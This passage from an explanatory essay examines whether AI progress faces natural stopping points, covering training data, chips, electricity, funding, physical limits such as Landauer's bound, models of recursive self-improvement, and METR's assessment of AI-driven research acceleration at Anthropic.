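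That period has begun, and pretraining has not stalled. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models even fell faster in 2026 than before. Text has not run out, partly because pretraining runs haven't grown as much as the projection assumed. Villalobos and colleagues expected models to exhaust the text at about 5 × 10²⁸ calculations per training run, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶. The projection assumes 20 tokens for each parameter, so a run of 10²⁶ calculations needs about 18 trillion tokens, or a sixteenth of the stock. Developers often use more text than that, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run, but even then plenty is left. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, reports that companies slowed the growth of pretraining because they had found better uses for the compute,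 mainly reinforcement learning.

Companies could pay people to write more, but Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Private messages and social media posts hold far more text, but using them would violate people's privacy and delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

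A cheaper option is to have a model rewrite existing pages as tutorials, tables or lists of questions and answers. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, describe such rewrites as a standard ingredient of pretraining. In their hardest test, with only 5 billion tokens of natural text available, they trained a model on that text, had it rewrite the text, and trained a second model of the same size on a mixture of the original and the rewrites. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the second model predicted new text better than the best model trained on natural text alone. A 3-billion-parameter model trained repeatedly on just the natural text got worse after three passes.

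It is surprising that training on rewritten text helps, since a rewrite can't contain any fact that was missing from both the original page and the rewriter. It probably helps because a model learns more from a fact that appears in several forms. Rewriting can therefore extend the supply of text, but it can't keep adding new knowledge of the world. The experiments are also tiny compared with commercial training runs. Still, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) cites a controlled study in which training was 5 to 10 times faster when about 30 percent of the mixture was rephrased text.

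Text that a model invents freely is riskier. A model produces rare words and facts a little less often than they appear in its training text, so the next model, trained on that output, produces them even less often. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) warns of this process, known as model collapse, and recommends tying generated text closely to real documents.

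Reinforcement learning avoids the shortage of text when a computer can check the answers. Each correct solution can become training data for the next model, and it adds new information because the checker has separated good reasoning from bad. 80,000 Hours thinks this largely solves the data bottleneck. That is probably true for mathematics and programming, but it can take years to learn whether a business strategy works, so training on that kind of work is limited by a shortage of feedback instead.

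*But won't we run out of data*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues more generally that people learn from far less data than models do, so much more efficient learning must be possible. A shortage would then delay AI only until somebody found out how. A twenty-year-old has heard and read perhaps a few hundred million words, and a large model trains on tens of thousands of times more. LeCun would also count everything the twenty-year-old has seen, but people blind from birth learn to speak and reason too. The argument shows that a better method exists, but not whether finding one will take two years or thirty.

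### Chips and electricity

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures all of the leading AI chips using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The supply of AI chips could grow quickly because TSMC shifted capacity from mobile phone chips. According to 80,000 Hours, AI chips now take up about half of TSMC's most advanced production, so one more doubling would use nearly all of it. After that, supply could grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories.

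The supply of computing power was still growing fast in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a 2.6-fold rise in computing capacity over a year. Capacity for running AI agents rose faster, by 4.6-fold, because newer chips also have better memory and connections. Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips, measured in computing power, doubled in a single quarter.

80,000 Hours thinks that from 2029 ASML might only be able to support 20 percent annual growth in the number of chips. If each chip also improved by 30 percent a year, total compute would grow by 56 percent a year. A tenfold increase would then take a little over five years, compared with about two years if compute tripled annually. That would be a severe slowdown, but compute would still be growing. A war over Taiwan could cut off new chips altogether, though companies could keep training models on the chips they already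 had.

For electricity, construction is a bigger problem than cost. Even if chip sales stay at their current level, 80,000 Hours expects AI to use at least 4 percent of US electricity by 2028, and another tenfold expansion would take that to 40 percent. AI companies could afford to pay two or three times the usual price, since electricity is a small part of their costs, but the power plants have to be built first. Local opposition adds to the delay. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reports an estimate by the bank UBS that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30 percent of the data centre capacity the US was due to add in 2028.

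An AI company with a fixed supply of electricity could still train better models every year, as long as two trends continued. According to *But won't we run out of data*, AI hardware becomes about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, and the compute needed for a given result halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Together, these rates cut the energy needed for that result about fourfold a year.

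### Money

In late 2026 money looked like the input most likely to run short. By 25 November an index of US chip companies had fallen more than 43 percent from its June record, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). Lenders were worried too. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reported that the cost of insuring the debts of Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave had reached record levels. Bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, were yielding almost 18 percent. Derek Halpenny of the bank MUFG, quoted in The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026), said higher interest rates were undermining confidence in how companies finance the expansion.

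80,000 Hours puts the yearly revenue of the leading AI developers at about $100 billion and calculates that it was growing 5.5-fold a year in 2026. Anthropic alone was spending on compute at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. However, builders have to borrow before the revenue arrives. A $10 billion training run is affordable now, but 80,000 Hours estimates that a further hundredfold expansion after 2028 would take trillions of dollars of investment. Nobody can raise that much on the promise of future revenue alone if interest rates are high.

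If investors stopped increasing budgets, better chips and algorithms alone would still make effective compute grow 4.5-fold a year, instead of 11-fold, according to Genewein and colleagues' figures. The 4.5-fold estimate is probably too optimistic, because researchers test new algorithms by running experiments, and with less new compute they could run fewer of them. But spending would have to collapse, not just stop growing, to bring progress near zero.

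AI funding collapsed during the "AI winters" between the 1970s and the 1990s. *But won't we run out of data* argues that another collapse is unlikely because those winters began when governments tired of paying for AI that didn't work, whereas today's products sell. That difference is real, but private investors can withdraw their money faster than governments. The internet may be a better precedent. The Nasdaq share index fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002, and many companies that had laid cables went bankrupt, but the cables stayed in the ground and more people went online every year. Chips wear out and become outdated much sooner than cables, so a long AI slump would waste more of what companies had built.

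### The falling cost of a given result

A fixed budget goes further each year partly because old abilities quickly become cheap. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score with the cheapest capable model fell 13-fold a year across five benchmarks. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

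Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese article on the research, gives the rates for other technologies. The last column is derived from those rates.

| Technology | Yearly fall in price | Time for the price to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed benchmark score, since 2023 | 13-fold | 11 months |
| DNA sequencing, 2001–2025 | 1.84-fold | 4 years |
| Computing, 1940–2001 | 1.51-fold | 6 years |
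| Lithium-ion batteries, 1991–2024 | 1.16-fold | 16 years |
| US household electricity, 1892–1973 | 1.05-fold | 47 years |

The 13-fold annual fall in costs is an average, and the fall slows over time. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) puts the average at 47 percent a quarter, but Pplware reports that costs fall by 66 percent a quarter when a model first reaches a score and by 32 percent two years later, or about 75-fold and 5-fold a year. The high early rate may partly reflect companies charging extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Developers may also train models specifically for the tests, and the record covers only three years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) arrives at a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year, which would still be extraordinary for another technology.

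Still, this measures the cost of catching up with earlier models. That cost would keep falling for a while even if the best models stopped improving, so it can't show that they will keep improving. Cheaper computation lets a company do more with a fixed budget, but the company can then charge only a fraction of last year's price for the same ability, so it has to keep producing something new to earn back what it borrowed.

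### How far away the physical limits are

Physical limits come closest to a natural stopping point because, unlike shortages of chips or money, they don't depend on what people build and fund. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how far away these limits are, measured in effective compute. It is presented as a rough research note, with less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions.

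Forethought bases its estimate for software on human learning. It assumes that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ calculations and that training GPT-6, which didn't yet exist, would take 10²⁹. If each of GPT-6's calculations were as useful as one of a brain's, its training would be 100,000 times less efficient than human learning. People also spend little of their lives studying, and evolution had to work within the limits of biology, so Forethought multiplies this figure by another 10⁴ to 10¹⁰. The result is between 10⁹ and 10¹⁵, and Forethought uses the middle of that range, a trillion.

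The table also shows how long each kind of room for growth would last at recent growth rates. The yearly rates are threefold for software, 1.4-fold for the energy efficiency of chips and 1.86-fold for the power that AI chips use. The rate for power is the 2.6-fold growth in capacity divided by the 1.4-fold gain in efficiency.

| Source of growth | Room left | Main assumption | Time until used up |
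|---|---|---|---|
| Software | A trillionfold | Training can become far more efficient than human learning | 25 years |
| Chip technology of the present kind | 200-fold | An estimate by Epoch AI | 16 years |
| Any chip technology that erases information | About 3 millionfold | Ten erased bits per operation | 45 years |
| Chip production with energy captured on Earth | 300,000-fold | AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold, and solar power multiplies total energy 3,000-fold | 20 years |
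| Chip production with all the Sun's energy | A further billionfold | Solar collectors in space capture everything the Sun emits | 54 years in total |

Forethought adds up the powers of ten and finds room for about 23 of them with energy captured on Earth and 32 with the whole Sun. Steady exponential growth would use up nearly all of that room within the lifetime of someone born today. Even on generous assumptions, then, AI can't keep growing at recent rates past the middle or end of this century. Forethought points out that progress would probably slow well before then.

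The software figure is the least certain. Nobody knows whether a machine's calculation and a brain's are equally useful, and estimates of how much the brain calculates differ by several powers of ten. Some of the projected improvement may also have already happened. Forethought assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ calculations, while Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than a thousandth of that. If those models are roughly as good as the one Forethought imagined, developers have already achieved a thousandfold of the trillionfold improvement.

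#### Landauer's bound

The limit for chips comes from thermodynamics. A memory cell that might hold 0 or 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow that uncertainty simply to vanish, so it has to pass into the surroundings as heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least energy this takes:

energy per erased bit = *kT* ln 2

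Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature, 300 kelvins, the result is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

An arithmetic operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and outputs 8, so it loses 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which makes the minimum energy 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per operation. Current chips use about 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, or about 3.5 million times the minimum.

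This comparison is rough and could be off in either direction. An ordinary circuit for multiplying 8-bit numbers contains hundreds of logic gates, most of which erase information. If it erased 300 bits instead of 10, the gap would shrink to about 100,000-fold. Landauer's minimum also applies only to very slow operations, while a chip has to switch quickly and reliably despite random heat. And much of a chip's energy goes into moving numbers between memory and processor, which the minimum doesn't cover.

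Engineers could avoid some erasures. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so in principle it can go below the bound. Nobody has yet built one that competes with ordinary chips. Using less precise numbers would also reduce the erasures per operation. Cooling the chip lowers the bound, but on Earth the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as this saves.

### Which ceiling comes first

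Even if the physical limits are far away, AI may never get near them. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling, shown in the table roughly from lowest to highest. The last column is an inference from his descriptions.

| Ceiling | Why progress would halt there | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| The starting AI | It has flaws that stop it from making better systems | A different starting point |
| Training data | Nobody has recorded the information needed for some skills | New data or experience |
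| The learning method | The best possible neural network uses compute poorly | A new method |
| The kind of hardware | The best possible silicon chip falls short of what physics allows | A new kind of chip |
| Available resources | The solar system has only one star | Slow expansion to other stars |
| Intelligence itself | No reasoner can know everything or win every game | Nothing |

A system can't exceed the lowest limit that applies to it. If neural networks turned out to have a low limit, a billion times more solar power would not get them past it. Self-improving AI might stop at one of the first three rows of this list, and different systems might stop at different levels. Ord observes that people who discuss self-improving AI sometimes assume it would stop only at the bottom row, and then imagine something close to omniscient.

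Complexity could also stop a system from improving before it reached the best version of its own design. Ord allows for a drag on progress that grows with capability until it cancels all the gains from research, perhaps because larger systems are harder to keep working. Progress would then level off in an S-curve, even if a simpler design could have gone much further.

Only the last ceiling is a natural stopping point for the whole field. Examples include the limits on predicting chaotic weather and the limits in mathematics and complexity theory. Similarly, even a perfect chess player would lose many games if it had to start without its queen. The first four ceilings limit particular systems, and researchers can get past them if they find an alternative. Progress could therefore halt at a low ceiling for a long time, but the halt need not be permanent.

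### Whether human ability is a ceiling

Ord's list doesn't include human ability, and the brain's design gives little reason to add it. A brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on roughly 20 watts and has to fit through the birth canal at birth. Its fastest nerve signals travel at about 120 metres per second, while signals in a computer travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. A 200-megawatt data centre uses as much power as ten million brains. The brain's limits arose from the demands of food and childbirth, which supports Chalmers's doubt that evolution has reached the upper bound of intelligence.

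Size and power aren't enough on their own, though. A sperm whale's brain weighs about five times as much as a person's, but sperm whales don't do science. *But won't we run out of data* points out that a person runs on about 100 watts, so general intelligence can't require a power station. This doesn't show that anything can exceed human intelligence. That claim depends on copying, since engineers who matched one brain with anything like its power use could run millions of copies together.

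By Forethought's figures, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ calculations over 30 years. That is about 10¹⁵ a second, or 5 × 10¹³ per joule at 20 watts, which is only five times the efficiency of a current chip. The brain's larger advantage is that it learns from little computation, which suggests that the room for improvement is in software.

The best-known objection comes from Kevin Kelly's *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017). Besides arguing that intelligence isn't a single scale, Kelly argues that it should be finite because temperature, speed and every other physical quantity are, and he asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum. But a finite maximum can be very far away. The fastest sprinters reach about 12 metres per second, and the speed of light is 25 million times higher.

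Kelly also argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't match specialised minds at each task. This is true when resources are fixed. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies that the trade-offs that constrain human cognition need not constrain machines. A brain that gave more tissue to arithmetic would have less for something else, but a company can add chips or combine several specialised models in one product. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on Princeton University's CITP Blog, also finds Kelly's case unconvincing and considers it almost certain that machines will eventually surpass people.

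Kelly makes a stronger argument against what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than the real thing only because they leave something out. A superhuman machine would therefore have to wait for slow experiments, just as people do.

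Humans are already known not to be at the maximum for some abilities. The best chess programs have ratings more than 700 points above the highest any person has reached, which means odds of over 50 to one in the program's favour. In mathematics, AI systems have solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades. A computer can check the results for most of these abilities, so they don't show whether humans are at the maximum in judgement, taste or leadership. But nobody has yet identified an ability in which machines reached the human level and then stopped because no higher level existed.

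## When AI does the research

A field with diminishing returns needs ever more research labour, and AI could supply it. A company could run thousands of copies of a system that can do research, and if the copies find a way to run it on half the chips, the company can run twice as many copies without buying more chips.

In a 1965 passage that Ord quotes, the mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design better machines than they can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The general process, in which AI systems help build better AI systems that then help build even better ones, is called recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term even when people do almost all the work and the gains soon taper off. In that broad sense it has already begun, but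 whether it can keep speeding itself up is an open question.

### The feedback loop as an equation

In the research equation, dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β), λ describes how well the efforts of different researchers add up and β how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. Suppose that AI now does all the research, and let *A* be the efficiency of its software, meaning how much research it gets out of each unit of compute. Research labour is then:

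L = C × A

*C* is the compute that runs the AI researchers. Putting this into the research equation gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, δ C^λ A^(λ−β). If *C* is fixed, this rate changes only with *A*. As the software improves, the rate rises if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. If they are equal, the rate stays constant, so progress is exponential.

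Each doubling of *A* doubles the labour, but the next doubling may need more than that. If λ is 1, the US economy's β of 3 means the next doubling needs eight times as much labour, while the β of 0.2 estimated for chips means twice as much is plenty.

When λ − β is 0.3, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.3, or 1.23, so the next doubling takes about 0.81 times as long. When λ − β is −0.3, the next doubling takes 1.23 times as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

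| | λ − β = 0.3 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 4.9 months | 6 months | 7.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 4 weeks | 6 months | 39 months |
| First 10 doublings together | 28 months | 5 years | 15 years |
| First 40 doublings together | 32 months | 20 years | About 8,900 years |

Forethought's middle guess is that software can improve roughly a trillionfold, or forty doublings, before it hits physical limits. In the left-hand column, software would get there in under three years. A loop above the threshold would therefore reach any natural stopping point much sooner than a loop below it, which could take thousands of years.

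The equation can't show whether such a point exists. Its diminishing returns can slow progress but never halt it, which Ord notes is a by-product of choosing a simple formula. He also points out that *A* measures efficiency, not intelligence, so the equation describes a "labour explosion". He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

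### How strong the loop might be

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to estimate whether better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating, assuming that AI could do every task in AI research and that compute stayed fixed. They first looked at how quickly the compute needed for a given result has fallen.

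| Kind of AI | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, training | 16 months |
| Translation, training | 4 to 6 months |
| The board game Go, training | 4 months |
| The video game Dota, training | 25 days |
| Language models, training | 8 months |
| Language models, cost of running | 3.6 months |

Nearly half the types of algorithms outside AI have hardly improved in decades when used on very large datasets, which is a reason not to read too much into this list. Eth and Davidson give the most weight to language models. They settled on about six months because the 8-month figure leaves out gains from the later stages of training, while the 3.6-month figure includes cheaper chips and thinner profit margins.

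Next they compared this with the growth in research effort. Their measure, *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If *r* is above 1, the efficiency gained from one doubling of effort is more than enough to supply the next. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives their range as 1 to 4 and cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year, or 1.2 doublings. At that rate, *r* is about 1.7 if efficiency doubles twice a year, and about 1.25 if it doubles every 8 months.

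Ord also uses the letter *r*, but defines it as 1 + λ − β, the power to which *A* is raised in the feedback equation. Eth and Davidson define *r* as λ/β. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, so the threshold is the same under both definitions, but other values differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, Eth and Davidson's *r* is 2 and Ord's is 1.3.

Only Ord's number measures how sharply progress accelerates. Eth and Davidson's *r* is also 2 if λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, but then each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, rather than 0.81 times. People who quote an *r* of 2 as evidence of an imminent explosion are therefore leaving out how sharply progress would accelerate.

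Tadepalli collects other estimates of Eth and Davidson's *r*, which fall on both sides of 1. The central estimates are 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 from two studies of computer vision, and 1.89 for language models, and most of the ranges include 1. Ord warns that feedback loops behave very differently above and below this threshold, while measurements of AI progress are rough. With estimates this close to 1, nobody can tell from past data which side AI research is on.

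### Why capability needs efficiency

The feedback equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks that can't easily substitute for one another. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on them per unit of compute, and it improves when AI does a task better or with less compute. Acceleration lasts only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough.

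Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough compute for the AI equivalent of 10,000 more. As AI learns to do more tasks, the company can move its people to the remaining ones, and research speeds up. But the total labour is still only equivalent to 11,000 researchers. Once AI can do 91 percent of the tasks, which matches its share of the labour (10,000 out of 11,000), learning to do the rest adds nothing, because the AI labour is spread so thinly that people are just as useful on the tasks it already does. From then on, a fixed workforce faces ever harder problems, and progress slows. More efficient software prevents this by enlarging the AI workforce, much as population growth enlarges the human one.

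Making AI more efficient without making it more capable is also not enough, because people still have to do the tasks that AI can't. Under Tadepalli's main estimate of how well tasks substitute for one another, even unlimited AI labour would raise research output at most sixfold if AI could do half the tasks, and at most about 370-fold if it could do 90 percent.

Tadepalli calculates a separate *r* for each kind of improvement. The figure for capability is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, but the figure for efficiency is only 1.07. Efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold. In 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, both figures exceeded 1 in 49 percent of cases. Tadepalli cautions that this isn't the probability of an explosion, since the data are too noisy and too old to estimate that.

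Nearly half of the uncertainty about the outcome comes from the rate of efficiency progress. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency led to a lasting acceleration, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. If nearly all of the fall beyond cheaper chips came from better software, the efficiency figure would be well above 2. But competition and training for the tests also contribute to the fall, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of it would carry over to AI research.

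### How long each round takes

In the left-hand column of the doubling table, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into 32 months. Taken literally, the equation implies that software would become infinitely efficient by then. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, but he thinks the usual explanation for why it won't happen, that progress will hit a ceiling, misses an earlier obstacle.

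The equation assumes that every improvement immediately starts helping to produce the next. In practice, somebody has to design a new model, train it and put it to work. Ord calls the time for one such round the generation time. If each round takes at least a week, at most about 52 rounds fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so the total after a year is finite, even if every round makes the system a thousand times better.

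Growth can therefore reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Rounds of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on all fit into one year. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit, so infinitely many can't finish by any date.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave an example in 1985. Suppose AI does the work that keeps computer speeds doubling, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after takes six months, and infinitely many take four years in total. The total is finite because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Even a system that squared its capability every round would never reach infinity if the rounds didn't get shorter.

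This makes an intermediate kind of growth much more likely than the standard equation suggests. If a system improves by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, and the rate keeps rising this way, it will outgrow any exponential but still be finite on every date. An observer who saw only those three months might easily mistake them for the start of growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can distinguish the two without strong assumptions about later growth.

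He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing today's lithography machines would take decades, and designing a better pretraining run takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds, but this changes the least of the three, and the agent would soon run out of useful changes if the model stayed the same.

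He derives a likely sequence from this. At first people do the research and progress is exponential. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter, moving from human speed towards machine speed, and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds can't get much shorter, progress settles into a faster exponential. Finally it approaches one of the ceilings he lists and levels off, as in the upper half of an S-curve.

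The faster exponential growth depends on each round improving the system by the same percentage, which Ord finds plausible but doesn't try to prove. If each round added only a fixed amount, growth would be linear. If each round instead took a month and made the system 50 percent better, it would improve 130-fold in a year. Ord stresses that AI progress could be dangerously fast even without an explosion, since a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

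### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research comes from inside Anthropic. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal benchmark scores, data on training and compute, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

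The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had estimated 1.7 in an earlier document, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic hasn't released.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, to AI. On a simple reading, Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace with AI's help and would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without it. Researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, though they told METR they see early signs that it will soon make important contributions on its own.

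Other measures give much larger numbers. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considers these answers very weak evidence. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

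METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding covers only one year, so it is evidence against an imminent plateau but provides little evidence about the 2030s.

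#### Reasons for doubt

Most tasks in the index have answers that are easy to check, and METR is unsure how far the acceleration extends to broader work. In its November update, models still failed at designing tests of AI, so their ability in at least one part of AI research lags well behind their benchmark results.

The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the acceleration shrinks to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's later adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning, which nostalgebraist suggested, would explain part of the difference, because it came in late 2025, when METR's comparison begins. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large role then, but thinks AI accounts for most of the acceleration now.

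Outsiders can't check that judgement, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

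METR took no payment for the study, and its staff had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Evidence that readers can't see seems to have changed the METR staff's minds, which is a reason to take the conclusion seriously, though a weaker one than being able to see the evidence.

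A doubling of speed doesn't show that the loop is above the threshold, since one would expect it from a very useful tool as well as early in an explosion. Suppose AI gives a company four times as much research labour and λ is 0.5. Research then goes twice as fast, since 4^0.5 is 2. If β is above 0.5, the pace will start falling again unless something keeps adding labour or compute. Anthropic's compute grew throughout the study, whereas the threshold concerns what would happen if that growth stopped.

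### What could hold the loop back

Employees may be right that they are 12 times as productive even if their company moves only twice as fast, because research includes work that AI doesn't speed up. The economist Benjamin Jones, who also proposed the burden of knowledge, modelled this kind of bottleneck with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones. They divide work into tasks that all have to get done, so the slowest tasks eventually limit overall progress. Tadepalli builds on their model.

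In the simplest version, the tasks follow one another. If AI does a share *s* of the work *m* times as fast and people do the rest at their old speed, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/m)

An AI that works 12 times as fast on 55 percent of the work doubles the overall speed. Even if it did that 55 percent instantly, the work overall would go only 2.2 times as fast. A company in this position gains far more from automating further tasks than from speeding up the tasks it has already automated.

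How serious this is depends on how quickly the human share of the work shrinks. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of METR's time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work people still do. If people now do 40 percent, two more doublings would leave them about 6 percent, and the greatest possible speed-up would rise from 2.5 times to almost 16 times. But this estimate assumes that AI fails at tasks only because they are long. An experienced researcher may take five minutes to decide which research question is worth a month of computing, and a longer time horizon wouldn't necessarily help an AI make that decision well.

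Nathan Lambert, known for his work on open language models, similarly argued in an April 2025 essay that forecasts of an intelligence explosion underrated how much progress comes from painstaking work on training data, which is harder to automate than writing code. METR's finding that AI still works mainly as an assistant fits his view so far. However, METR also found no data bottleneck for the coming year, which doesn't fit his view, though the evidence for that finding is among the hardest for outsiders to assess.

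Ramez Naam calculated that the loop was five to ten times too weak to sustain itself in September 2026, when people still did much of the research. His result need not contradict Eth and Davidson, who were describing a loop in which AI did everything. A loop can be far too weak today and still cross the threshold once AI takes over the last few tasks. Naam's argument most weakens forecasts that extend today's acceleration in a straight line to an explosion, because the tasks left until last may be the hardest to automate.

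#### Compute for experiments

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If every test takes a fixed amount of compute, a company with a million AI researchers and the same chips as before will have a long queue of untested ideas. Tadepalli leaves this problem out of the model. Published estimates of how well labour can replace experimental compute range from not at all to easily.

Counting compute as a research input substantially changes the threshold. Suppose research effort depends equally on staff, which grows 2.3-fold a year, and compute, which grows fourfold. Effort then doubles about 1.6 times a year. If software efficiency doubles twice a year, Eth and Davidson's *r* falls from 1.7 to 1.25. If compute then stops growing, AI can increase only the labour half of the effort, so progress would slow down unless *r* were above 2.

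Eth and Davidson recognise the problem and reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles every six months, the same chips can run four times as many experiments of a given kind a year later. Both halves of the effort then grow as the software improves, and the threshold goes back to 1. This argument works if researchers can learn what they need from small models. It is much weaker if the benefits of some ideas show up only in the largest models, because those models would grow with the efficiency gains and the experiments would need as much compute as before.

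They give a similar answer to the objection that training each new model takes months. More efficient training can produce the same model in less time, so training runs could get shorter as the loop speeds up. But a company that uses a doubling of efficiency to halve its training time can't also use it to train a better model. Training runs also can't keep getting shorter forever, so Ord's limit on generation time still applies.

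#### Experiments in the physical world

Kevin Kelly objects that even a superhuman physicist would have to wait for experiments. This applies less to AI research than to most sciences, because its experiments are calculations, but it applies fully to chips. Testing a new manufacturing process means building equipment, making chips with it and measuring them, and a new factory takes years to build. The feedback loop through software could therefore run much faster than the one through hardware. Eth and Davidson still regard their assumption of fixed hardware as cautious, since companies would almost certainly keep adding chips while AI did the research.

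The need for physical experiments also limits what an AI could learn from a fast software loop. Ord notes that even unlimited effective compute might not make an AI capable in fields where nobody has a clean way to score the results, and in medicine the results can't be scored until the trials finish.

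## What follows for expectations about AI

If nothing in the subject itself will ever end progress in machine learning, forecasters can rule out a future in which AI stops improving because no better system is possible. That matters for how far AI may eventually go. But it doesn't show when any advance will happen, because a field with no natural end can still stall for fifty years. It also doesn't show which abilities will come first.

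### How forecast dates have moved

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has repeatedly revised its forecast of when AI will take over AI research. Its best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, was published in 2025 and put this in 2027. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the forecasters' median dates then moved later, towards 2030.

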